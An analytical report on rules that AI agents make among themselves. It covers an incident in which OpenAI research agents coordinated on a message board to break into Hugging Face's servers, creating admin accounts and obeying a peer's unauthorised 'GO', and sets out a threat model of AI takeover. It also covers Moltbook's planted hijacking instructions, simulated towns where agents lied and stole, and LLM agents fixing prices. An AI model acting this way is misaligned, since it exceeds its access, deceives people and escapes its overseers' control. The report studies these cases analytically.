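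Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, some only briefly. The investigators had their analysis agents look at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each with every motive it expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
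| Finding a solution, or other agents' attempts at the task | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these tags closely, but the tags suggest that talk of "peers" and "the collective" explains less of the agents' behaviour than the most striking messages imply. Almost every agent wanted something that might help with its own task. However, agents also shared discoveries freely when they had nothing to gain, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding.

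The agents often knew that they were doing something they should not. A check of between 10 and 30 transcripts found many remarks to that effect and no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe only one complete refusal, by an agent that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. They don't say how many agents refused in total. If more than 90% of the 533 joined, at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with something else. OpenAI quotes other agents that "walked away", including one that called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't", but it doesn't say how many there were either.

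The agents also observed some limits during the attack. One agent with access to a stranger's email account wanted to write to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face's servers vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking a person into granting access), and the first agent dropped it. The vetoing agent seems to have regarded deceiving a human as worse than breaking into a company.

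In another case, an agent paused because it recognised that it should not harm real systems. Another agent in the group then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, although nobody with authority over either agent had authorised this. The first agent carried on, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised the alarm on the board instead, treating it as the body to report to.

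OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also found that such communication became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. This helps explain how the group formed, since agents that had learned to take instructions from the agents they worked with also took them from agents they didn't know.

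### The five questions

1. Who made the rules? The agents did, so this is a case of own rules. But HOLD, VETO and owner are words from the ordinary working life of human teams, and the research model was in training while the first message boards existed. The agents put their rules together from material that people had supplied.

2. What upheld them? Mostly usefulness, since an agent that ignored a HOLD might wreck work it hoped to benefit from. Reproaches and appeals to promises did some of the rest. There was little beyond that. Anyone could post under any name until the signatures came in, which made it difficult to shut out an agent that kept breaking the rules.

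3. Could humans see them? The messages sat on OpenAI's own server, in heavily abbreviated English. But OpenAI had not applied its system for monitoring agents' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Reading the messages would not have been enough to understand them, either. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

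4. Could humans change or stop them? Erasing the messages on 6 July bought two days. According to OpenAI, its staff disabled 311 repositories on 20 July that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model, and it later paused some training of newer models. Nobody tried to change the rules from inside. Before the signatures this might have been fairly easy, because a human could have posted HOLD under a coordinator's name and some agents would probably have obeyed. The signatures, which the agents introduced to protect themselves from one another, would have made it harder.

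5. Who answers in law? Breaking into a company's servers is a crime in most countries when a person does it, so this is a breach. It may also be a case with no addressee, because no human at OpenAI intended the attack. OpenAI ran the agents and is the obvious party to ask for compensation, although EU law has gaps where agents act as a group.

### An early machine society?

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, compared the incident with the cheating by AI models that researchers knew of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company. Agents would first keep a hidden foothold on the company's computers. They would then draw in newer and more capable models and tamper with the systems meant to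 detect them, while people handed over more and more of the company's work. She expected leading models to be capable of the first step within about six months.

Her argument rests on the direction of change, which the evidence supports. The agents cooperated in far greater numbers than in earlier known cases, and their projects outlived the agents that began them. OpenAI calls the group an "ecosystem" and reports that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and instead pursued access and credentials for the swarm. But there is no agreed scale for measuring "half of the way". The takeover she describes also requires agents that want to persist and stay hidden from people, and she accepts that these agents made little effort to hide. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid human notice.

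The case for calling this a society is weaker still. All the agents belonged to one company and ran on two of its models. Nearly all of them had the same goal, to pass a test. Leibo and colleagues use the word only for groups that stay together despite lasting disagreement, and the agents that disagreed most seriously with this group left it. The group also depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not expected their budgets to run out. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

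Moore's semi-autonomous social field is a better description. OpenAI could intervene in this one whenever it chose, but it did not connect what it saw on its own network with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

The group's short life deserves only limited weight, because the five days partly reflect the period the investigators examined. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and they continued to use what they found in the store after 13 July. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

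## Moltbook and the simulated towns

The agents on OpenAI's message board were all trying to pass the same test, whereas the members of an ordinary society have different aims and still have to live together. In 2026 researchers could look for something like that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and in a handful of simulated towns whose inhabitants ran on language models. Agents in both settings wrote laws and constitutions, but there is much less evidence that they obeyed them.

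### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and worked much like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities called "submolts". People could read it but were not supposed to post. It was built around OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site's creator, Matt Schlicht, said he had left all the coding to his own AI assistant.

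An owner gave the agent a sign-up link, and the agent registered itself. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how the agent operated after that. One file set its personality. Another, which Moltbook supplied, contained instructions for using the site and suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped "your human" with that day. In a cycle known as the heartbeat, the agent became active at intervals of four hours or more, read some posts, decided whether to write anything and went dormant again.

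More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. On 29 January a post announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets were still unfilled. This was the start of Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and moulting. Other posts proclaimed a "Claw Republic" and a "Molt Magna Carta", declared humanity obsolete, or discussed inventing a secret language.

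Most of the site was duller. In its early days, Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* reported that the most upvoted post was an account of a routine coding job. At about the same time, thezvi's *Welcome to Moltbook* listed the top posts, several of which promoted cryptocurrencies. At least two agents claimed the right to rule the others, but there was no sign that anyone took orders from them.

### Who was doing the writing

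Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents. Then the security firm Wiz found that the site had left its database open to the public, which showed about 17,000 human accounts behind those agents, an average of 88 agents each. An owner could register thousands of agents with a simple script. Moltbook's count of agents later rose to 2.8 million, but many of them never did anything. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, combined ten public datasets covering the site's first month and could trace the activity of about 148,000 agents.

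The open database also let anyone post under any agent's name. Even without that access, an owner could tell an agent exactly what to write. So the most obvious objection to using Moltbook as evidence is that humans controlled what the agents posted.

Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of agents' posts. An agent running only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in will make them less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.0.

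These percentages are less reliable than they look. An agent that posts without human interference at a random half of its wake-ups would score about 0.7, which falls in Li's uncertain middle range. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. Yet a script that someone wrote to post spam every hour would also count as autonomous. Li had no sample of posts known to be human-prompted to check the method against.

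Li relies instead on a shutdown in early February, when the site closed to repair the breach and cancelled every agent's login key. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, which is consistent with their owners operating them by hand. But over the first three days after reopening, 47.9% of the agents that posted had regular timing, compared with 9.2% before the shutdown. Li says this is because heartbeat agents could return without a human's help, but that is hard to reconcile with the cancelled keys.

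Li's work on origins is more useful. Li looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, and none came from an agent that clearly posted at regular intervals. The first Crustafarian posted at irregular intervals. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own file of suggestions. The religion existed mostly in news coverage, since Crustafarian posts made up only 0.51% of the total before the shutdown and 0.18% after it.

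*When Agents Talk* (2026) goes further and argues that the owner, through the personality file, determines what an agent believes and which topics it takes up. Feng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Only 5.8% of posts clearly matched the interests declared in the agent's public profile, and after a week an agent's output resembled its own profile about as closely as it resembled another agent's. But a public profile is not the same as a private personality file, so both findings could be right.

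Astral Codex Ten offers a small piece of evidence against the puppet theory. Its author asked his own copy of Claude to join Moltbook, and it wrote comments much like the others there. Language models can produce this sort of material without anyone dictating it, which also strengthens the objection that the models were playing a part.

### Whether the agents restrained one another

Agents on Moltbook mostly did not engage with each other. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first's posts about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. In Feng and colleagues' larger dataset, the figure was 2.9%, and two-thirds of posts got no comments.

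Votes may have had more effect than conversation. Feng and colleagues report that popular agents wrote more after their most upvoted post than before it, and interpret this as a response to reward. But an agent whose most popular post happened to come early would show the same pattern even if it ignored votes.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) is one of two studies that looked for sanctions. Manik and Wang searched 39,026 posts for instructing words such as "run", "use" or "must", and found some in 18.4%. Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "risky". Manik and Wang see this as the beginnings of social regulation. But their method counts keywords, so the result may only mean that posts about running software attract talk about security. They also could not tell whether any agent followed an instruction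 or dropped it after a warning.

Feng and colleagues had a better test, because one kind of bad conduct on Moltbook was easy to identify. In a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, each post was a short line of code in a fixed format. On 9 February these made up 96% of all posts, and they spread into communities about other subjects. One agent there complained that every other post was spam and that there were "zero actual conversations". Of 886 posts in such communities that discussed the scheme, 305 were complaints.

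The agents clearly disapproved, but nothing suggests that their complaints had any consequences for the spammers, as a sanction would. There were nearly 600,000 mbc-20 posts in the month, or about 2,000 for each complaint. In another flood, four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments Li collected, nearly all on a single day. That flood stopped after the platform intervened.

The token format was probably the most widely followed rule on Moltbook. It shaped hundreds of thousands of posts, because a post in any other format would not trade a token. By contrast, nobody has shown that Moltbook's Magna Carta changed anything. Nobody can tell from the data who designed the token format or how many people ran the accounts that used it, so it is weak evidence of a rule made by machines. It does suggest looking for such rules in dull, repetitive messages that carry out a task.

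### Five towns with the same laws

Simulated towns avoid the puppet problem because the experimenters control who writes what. In May 2026 Emergence AI, a company that develops software for agents, published results from five such towns. The company's own report is *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and a paper by its staff, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller account.

Each town had ten agents and ran for about fifteen days. The agents had jobs but no common task. Their energy ran down constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could get more by stealing them or by winning a grant. To win a grant, an agent presented its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved one. Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and a proposal passed with 70% of the vote. A separate software agent,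 the Town Hall Administrator, then carried it out.

Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The crimes in the table are punches, thefts and arson attacks that succeeded.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about 4 days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
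| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Two towns died out, for different reasons. The Grok town turned violent on its first day, when one agent punched another, who punched back. An hour later, a third agent stole credits. GPT-5-mini's agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. The constitution required them to vote, but they never did, so the town could not have passed a sanction against anyone.

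The Claude town had no crimes, but its agents were not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty there, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others that it had none and would soon shut down. The 18 cases came from only a few episodes, because the same lie told to five agents counted as five cases. The paper is inconsistent about whether lying was against the rules.

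### Did bad company corrupt the Claude agents?

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, which had been peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. If so, testing a model on its own would not reliably show how it behaves among others.

Akkil and colleagues report that the town had two Claude agents. One committed no violations, and the other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice.

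This looks more like retaliation than learning. It could even be a crude sanction, since the thefts harmed an arsonist whom nobody else had stopped. But a victim taking revenge is different from a community upholding a rule, and Kade broke the law against theft.

Grok agents showed a larger change in the opposite direction, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. With three Grok agents and one published run, this difference could easily be due to chance or to the jobs they had, but the same is true of Kade's three offences. The mixed town is better evidence that agents' behaviour depends on which other agents they live with than that mixing makes it worse.

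The town's crime figures also call for caution, because the report counts 352 crimes and the paper counts 237. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the paper's 237. Crime levelled off late in the run. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint, but according to the report, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

Emergence AI says that it ran each town several times with broadly similar outcomes, but it published the numbers for only one run of each. It used four of the developers' cheaper models, all now out of date. The company also uses the results to argue for formally verified safety systems (software that checks mathematically defined conditions before an agent may act), so it may be inclined to find problems that such systems would address. However, it has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts.

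### The town as a stage

The programmer Simon Willison called Moltbook's posts "complete slop" and said the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. This objection applies even more to the simulated towns, because the experimenters scripted much of what happened in them.

Every agent's instructions listed punching as a way to gain influence, a few words before stating that violence was criminal. According to its description, the arson tool was to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The town's "Conflict Mediator" was instructed to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary. A model trained on many novels and given a "character" could reasonably interpret these instructions as calling for someone to commit arson.

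All five towns had this script, so the script alone cannot explain why one had no crimes and another had 683. The models also differ in how they play the part. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by thezvi, argues that what matters is that AIs act as if they had wants and goals, whether or not they really do. This is right about damage, because an agent that plays a burglar and uses real passwords has still broken in. It is less helpful for predicting behavior, because an agent that burns an imaginary library may behave quite differently when it believes the library is real. The crime counts are little evidence of what it would do then.

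The script also shaped the laws. On the first day, the Claude town adopted an "Inaction Tax" on agents that did nothing. The Resource Strategist proposed it. Emergence AI had instructed this agent to push for taxes and penalties and to build an economy that would "punish inaction", though the other agents could have voted the tax down.

### Laws on paper and laws that worked

The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, and its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour, despite a warning in their instructions against voting for everything. Akkil and colleagues counted the articles but did not measure whether the agents complied with them.

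In the mixed town, proposals were sometimes reported as carried out or in force when they were not. The survivors agreed to create a new agent called Lux, and the administrator marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent days drafting a protocol to welcome it and published an open letter about how its arrival would change everything. In another case, Flora announced that Article 15 was in force after the town had rejected it.

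Corruption was mostly talk too. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two deals across all five towns. One of those fell through when the agent that had been paid, in the mixed town, returned the money and announced that its "Signal" was not for sale. The incident is small, but it is better evidence of a norm than the 32 articles, because the agent gave up money it needed to stay alive.

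Some votes did have real effects. Agents in the towns could vote to delete an agent, and Mira, one of the two violent Gemini agents, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. That law worked because the platform's software, which people had supplied, carried out the agents' decision. The agents on OpenAI's message board had no software to enforce their instructions, yet some still waited when another agent posted HOLD.

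A lasting rule also has to reach newcomers. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from the technology company Cognizant, agents make artifacts that others can find and build on. Some of these artifacts helped agents coordinate or worked as small institutions, and the study reports that norms and inequalities of power arose through repeated interactions. In this respect it comes closer to a lasting society than Emergence World, where no town gained a new member. But a program called the AI Anthropologist labelled the agents' behavior, so some of the findings depend on one machine's interpretation of others. Even if a text survives its author, agents may not follow it, just as none followed the welcome protocol for Lux.

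### Stopping them, and finding someone to blame

People could easily stop any of these populations. Emergence AI owned its towns and could shut them down. Moltbook went offline within days of opening, and when it came back, no agent could post until it had a new key. Three-quarters of the 629 agents that Li had classed as autonomous early on did not post again in the following days.

Assigning responsibility was harder. Anyone could read the posts, but even researchers could not reliably tell whether an agent or its owner had written them. Li cites an estimate that 2.6% of Moltbook's content contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read it. If such a post made somebody's assistant give away a password, the obvious person to pursue in law would be whoever planted the instruction. But that person could be hard to identify. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*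 (2026) reports that agents did not have to be linked to an owner, and while the database was exposed, the name on a post did not prove who had written it.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI research group. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reports that existing customers could keep using the site "temporarily". It also quotes Meta's Vishal Shah, who said the reason for the purchase was the team's method of verifying agents and keeping a registry in which each is "tethered" to a human owner. An injured party could use such a registry to find an agent's owner, but not to establish whether the owner had chosen the agent's words.

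## Markets in which machines set the terms

A registry like Meta's can tie an agent to its owner, which may be enough for a single purchase. A shopper who tells an agent to buy a kettle for under $40 has to pay for it. Baronchelli calls such a person the "author" of the deal, a term from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

When agents bargain with one another, they can set a minimum price that nobody authorised, even though somebody authorised each sale. Suppose thousands of agents have bargained over kettles until no seller's agent accepts less than $35. People who have never used an agent then pay at least $35 too, because they buy from the same sellers.

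The kettles are invented, but economists have watched pricing programs much simpler than language models arrive at something similar.

### How two programs learn to keep a price up

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two sellers each use a Q-learning program to set prices. The program learns by trial and error and keeps a table of scores, with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Here a situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the last period, and an action is one of 15 prices to charge next, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. Each score estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for slightly less.

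In each period, both programs look up the last pair of prices and usually charge whatever has the highest score. Sometimes they pick a price at random instead, though less and less often as time goes on. Each program then corrects the one score it has just used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the score, and δ is the weight on future profit. Calvano and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.95 in the runs they studied most closely. If the old score is 600, the profit is $30 and the best score in the new situation is 610, the new score is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 610), or about 601.4. The formula contains no instruction to cooperate. The other seller affects the score only through the last prices and the profit.

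To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used an index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what a seller earns when both sellers choose their best price for a single period, ignoring later periods. The monopoly profit is what a seller earns when one owner sets both prices. The index is therefore 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel.

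Suppose the study's cost and demand figures are in dollars and there are 100 potential buyers. The product costs $1 to supply. Competing sellers charge about $1.47 and earn $22.30 each per period, while a monopolist would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.70 on each product. Sellers that earn $32.00 score (32.0 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or 0.85, which was the average score for two sellers. Three sellers averaged 0.64 and four averaged 0.56.

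High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn them more. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and left the other alone. In a typical pair that had settled on $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to around $1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average.

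A further check supports this reading. A program with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and the threat of punishment does not deter one that gives little weight to future profit. Both kinds ended up charging close to the competitive price.

In the naming game, an agent gains nothing by leaving a convention that the others follow. These sellers could gain in the short run by cutting their prices, but the threat of a price war stops them. In this report's terms, the high price is closer to a norm than a convention, because the machines themselves punish sellers that depart from it.

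The main weakness of the experiment is how slowly the programs learn. With typical settings they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour, or about 19 months for one that changes them every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few businesses would tolerate even the early stages, when the programs pick most of their prices at random.

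### Language models need no practice

A language model has learned a good deal about business before it sets its first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in charge of two competing sellers for 300 periods. Each agent received its own costs and sales, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written for itself. The agents could not send messages. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit but did not tell them that the competitor was also a machine.

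Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without intending collusion, so a regulator who read the instructions would find nothing to object to.

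The agents' notes give part of the explanation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences about their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the written plans affected prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it set the price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much.

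This shows that the plans influence prices, although a 5% change leaves most of the markup unexplained. The evidence for punishment is weaker than in Calvano and colleagues' study. When a competitor's price was ten cents lower, agents given the first version of the instructions charged about one cent less in the next period, and those given the second version charged about a fifth of a cent less. Fish and colleagues also define collusion more loosely, as any price above the competitive level that a learning algorithm produces and no human designed. By that definition, the result is solid. They later found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

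Having more sellers may not solve the problem. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports only three runs of a simulation in which five GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce and a simulated market set the price. Average prices were 12–32% above the competitive level. The larger firms held back production, while the smallest produced more than it would have under competition and took advantage of the high price, much as small members of human cartels do.

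Mixing different kinds of agents may help more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that two identical agents that give weight to future profit can keep prices high. Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents raised prices by 57%, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Prices fell when the two agents differed. Fish and colleagues also paired different agents and still found prices above the competitive level, so variety probably weakens the effect without removing it. The fragility paper adds that language models, unlike Q-learning programs, respond to plain-language instructions, and it tested an instruction to avoid collusion. A firm could add such an instruction at no cost, but would have little reason to if it lowered profits.

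These markets are all simulated. For real markets, Fish and colleagues cite research finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at other firms. Collusion would produce that pattern, but so would software that was better at working out what customers will pay.

### Agents that write to one another

Agents that can message one another can propose prices directly instead of hinting at them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run competing simulated vending machines. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to the other agents. The model's reasoning later included the statement "my pricing coordination worked".

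Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

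Sol's trick illustrates that cartels are hard to hold together, for machines as well as people, but some models keep trying to form them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the gap could be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination, so the volume of email does not explain all of the difference.

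### What cartel law can reach

The emails are the easier problem for the law. Competition authorities normally go after explicit agreements between competitors, and a message proposing a minimum price of $2.15 is the sort of evidence they look for. If real firms' agents sent it, it would breach an existing rule. A court would still have to decide whether a firm has agreed to something when its agent has, and the firm would say that it never authorised the agent to break the law.

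The Q-learning sellers made no agreement. Two petrol stations that can see each other's signs can also learn not to start a price war without making an agreement, and the law generally allows this. This gap in the law mattered less when people set all the prices. Calvano and colleagues quote a review of early laboratory experiments, in which people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, although some later experiments found more collusion. When four of the programs competed, they still got more than half of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

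It may also be impossible to show that anyone intended the result, because a firm may not know what its software has learned. Fish and colleagues imagine an honest merchant who asks the model whether it will collude. When they put the question to ChatGPT, it answered that it would not, and that collusion is illegal and unethical. They also quote a law firm that advises its clients not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because a regulator might interpret it as a signal to competitors. That may be sensible advice for each client, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out how prices are set.

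Lawmakers and prosecutors have so far concentrated on cases where competitors share something, such as data. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024 for using confidential data from competing landlords to make those recommendations. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop its software from using competing landlords' confidential data to calculate rents, and to train its models on such data only when it is at least a year old. It also accepted an outside monitor.

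California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term covers any pricing algorithm that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law also forbids coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms.

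Neither answer would do much about the sellers in the experiments, because they shared no confidential data, only prices that anyone could see. In California, two shops that use the same language model and watch each other's prices might count as users of a common algorithm, but somebody would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion. The learned price is an example of a rule that machines developed themselves, and no firm is liable for it as long as the law requires an agreement.

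One alternative is to hold firms responsible for knowing what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm could adapt Calvano and colleagues' experiment by running its pricing software against a copy of a competitor's in a simulation, forcing a price cut and checking whether a price war follows, which it couldn't do with a human manager. The copy would have to be a fair imitation of the competitor's software, though, and a regulator would have to decide how harsh a response is too harsh, because firms also match competitors' lower prices in ordinary competition.

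### Losing a negotiation without noticing

High prices hurt buyers as a group. When agents negotiate for individuals, some people can also do worse than others because of the model representing them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who let agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025.

A Claude agent interviewed each person, who had $100 to spend, about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without checking with their owners. In the market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People brought in the goods and exchanged them, including a snowboard that one of them already owned.

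Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences, since the median item sold for $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

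People could not make up for a weaker agent by giving it better instructions. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found no significant effect on what they earned or paid after adjusting for the higher prices they had initially asked for.

The people whose agents did worse mostly didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals that Opus made and 4.06 for Haiku's. Baronchelli thinks people had no way to see the deal they might have got. That is true of most markets but not entirely of this one, because Anthropic showed people their results from all four runs and asked for a ranking. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could be due to chance.

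The participants may have overlooked the gap because they did not care much about a few dollars, and a similar gap in a salary or a mortgage would be easier to notice. They were also Anthropic employees who volunteered, which makes them an unusual group. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for the stronger one, so it benefits from a finding that the stronger model pays for itself. Still, people can compare prices for a ruby or a bike, but not for most things an agent might negotiate. If people overlooked the gap here, they would probably overlook it in the terms of an insurance policy.

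### Offers written by people

People can also be disadvantaged without using an agent themselves. In a study summarised by Baronchelli, Laurito and colleagues asked assistants built on language models to choose between comparable items, including consumer products and academic papers, some described by people and others by language models. The assistants tended to favour the items described by language models, and did so more than human judges did. Laurito and colleagues raise the possibility that such assistants implicitly discriminate against humans as a class.

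The assistants preferred the machine-written descriptions more strongly than the human judges did, which suggests that the assistants were responding to something people value less or not at all. If the judges had liked the descriptions just as much, the descriptions might simply have been better.

This preference can spread without anyone being punished. Once enough buyers use assistants, a seller who writes her own descriptions sells less and has a good reason to let a model write them. The whole market would then follow a rule that offers should sound like a language model, though no one had proposed it. Sellers might also learn other tricks. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study of "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. Their methods complement each other and harm buyers, even though the platforms and sellers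 have no agreement.

A seller who loses out in this way would find it hard to complain, because the disadvantage appears only when many sales are added up. In each sale, the buyer chose an assistant and accepted its recommendation, and the assistant chose between two offers that were about equally good.

### Stopping a market for five seconds

Machines have traded with one another on stock exchanges for years, and people have found a way to govern them there as a group. On 6 May 2010, a large automated selling program interacted with high-frequency traders, programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. In what became known as the Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

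The fall in the main stock-index future (a contract to buy or sell the whole index at a later date) ended after the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. The pause gave the other programs and their owners time to place buy orders. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash.

Within weeks, regulators approved a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands. Exchanges now refuse trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

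These rules belong to the venue and apply to every order, whoever sent it. They work without anyone knowing what a program was trying to do or whether its owner was at fault. They also work as fast as the traders do, while a regulator who had to find the responsible program first would have acted long after the crash was over.

Online shops often have no limits on how fast prices can rise. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a book about the biology of flies cost $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the rise and tracked it. It did no harm, because nobody had to buy the book, but a simple limit on the rate of increase would have stopped it on the first day.

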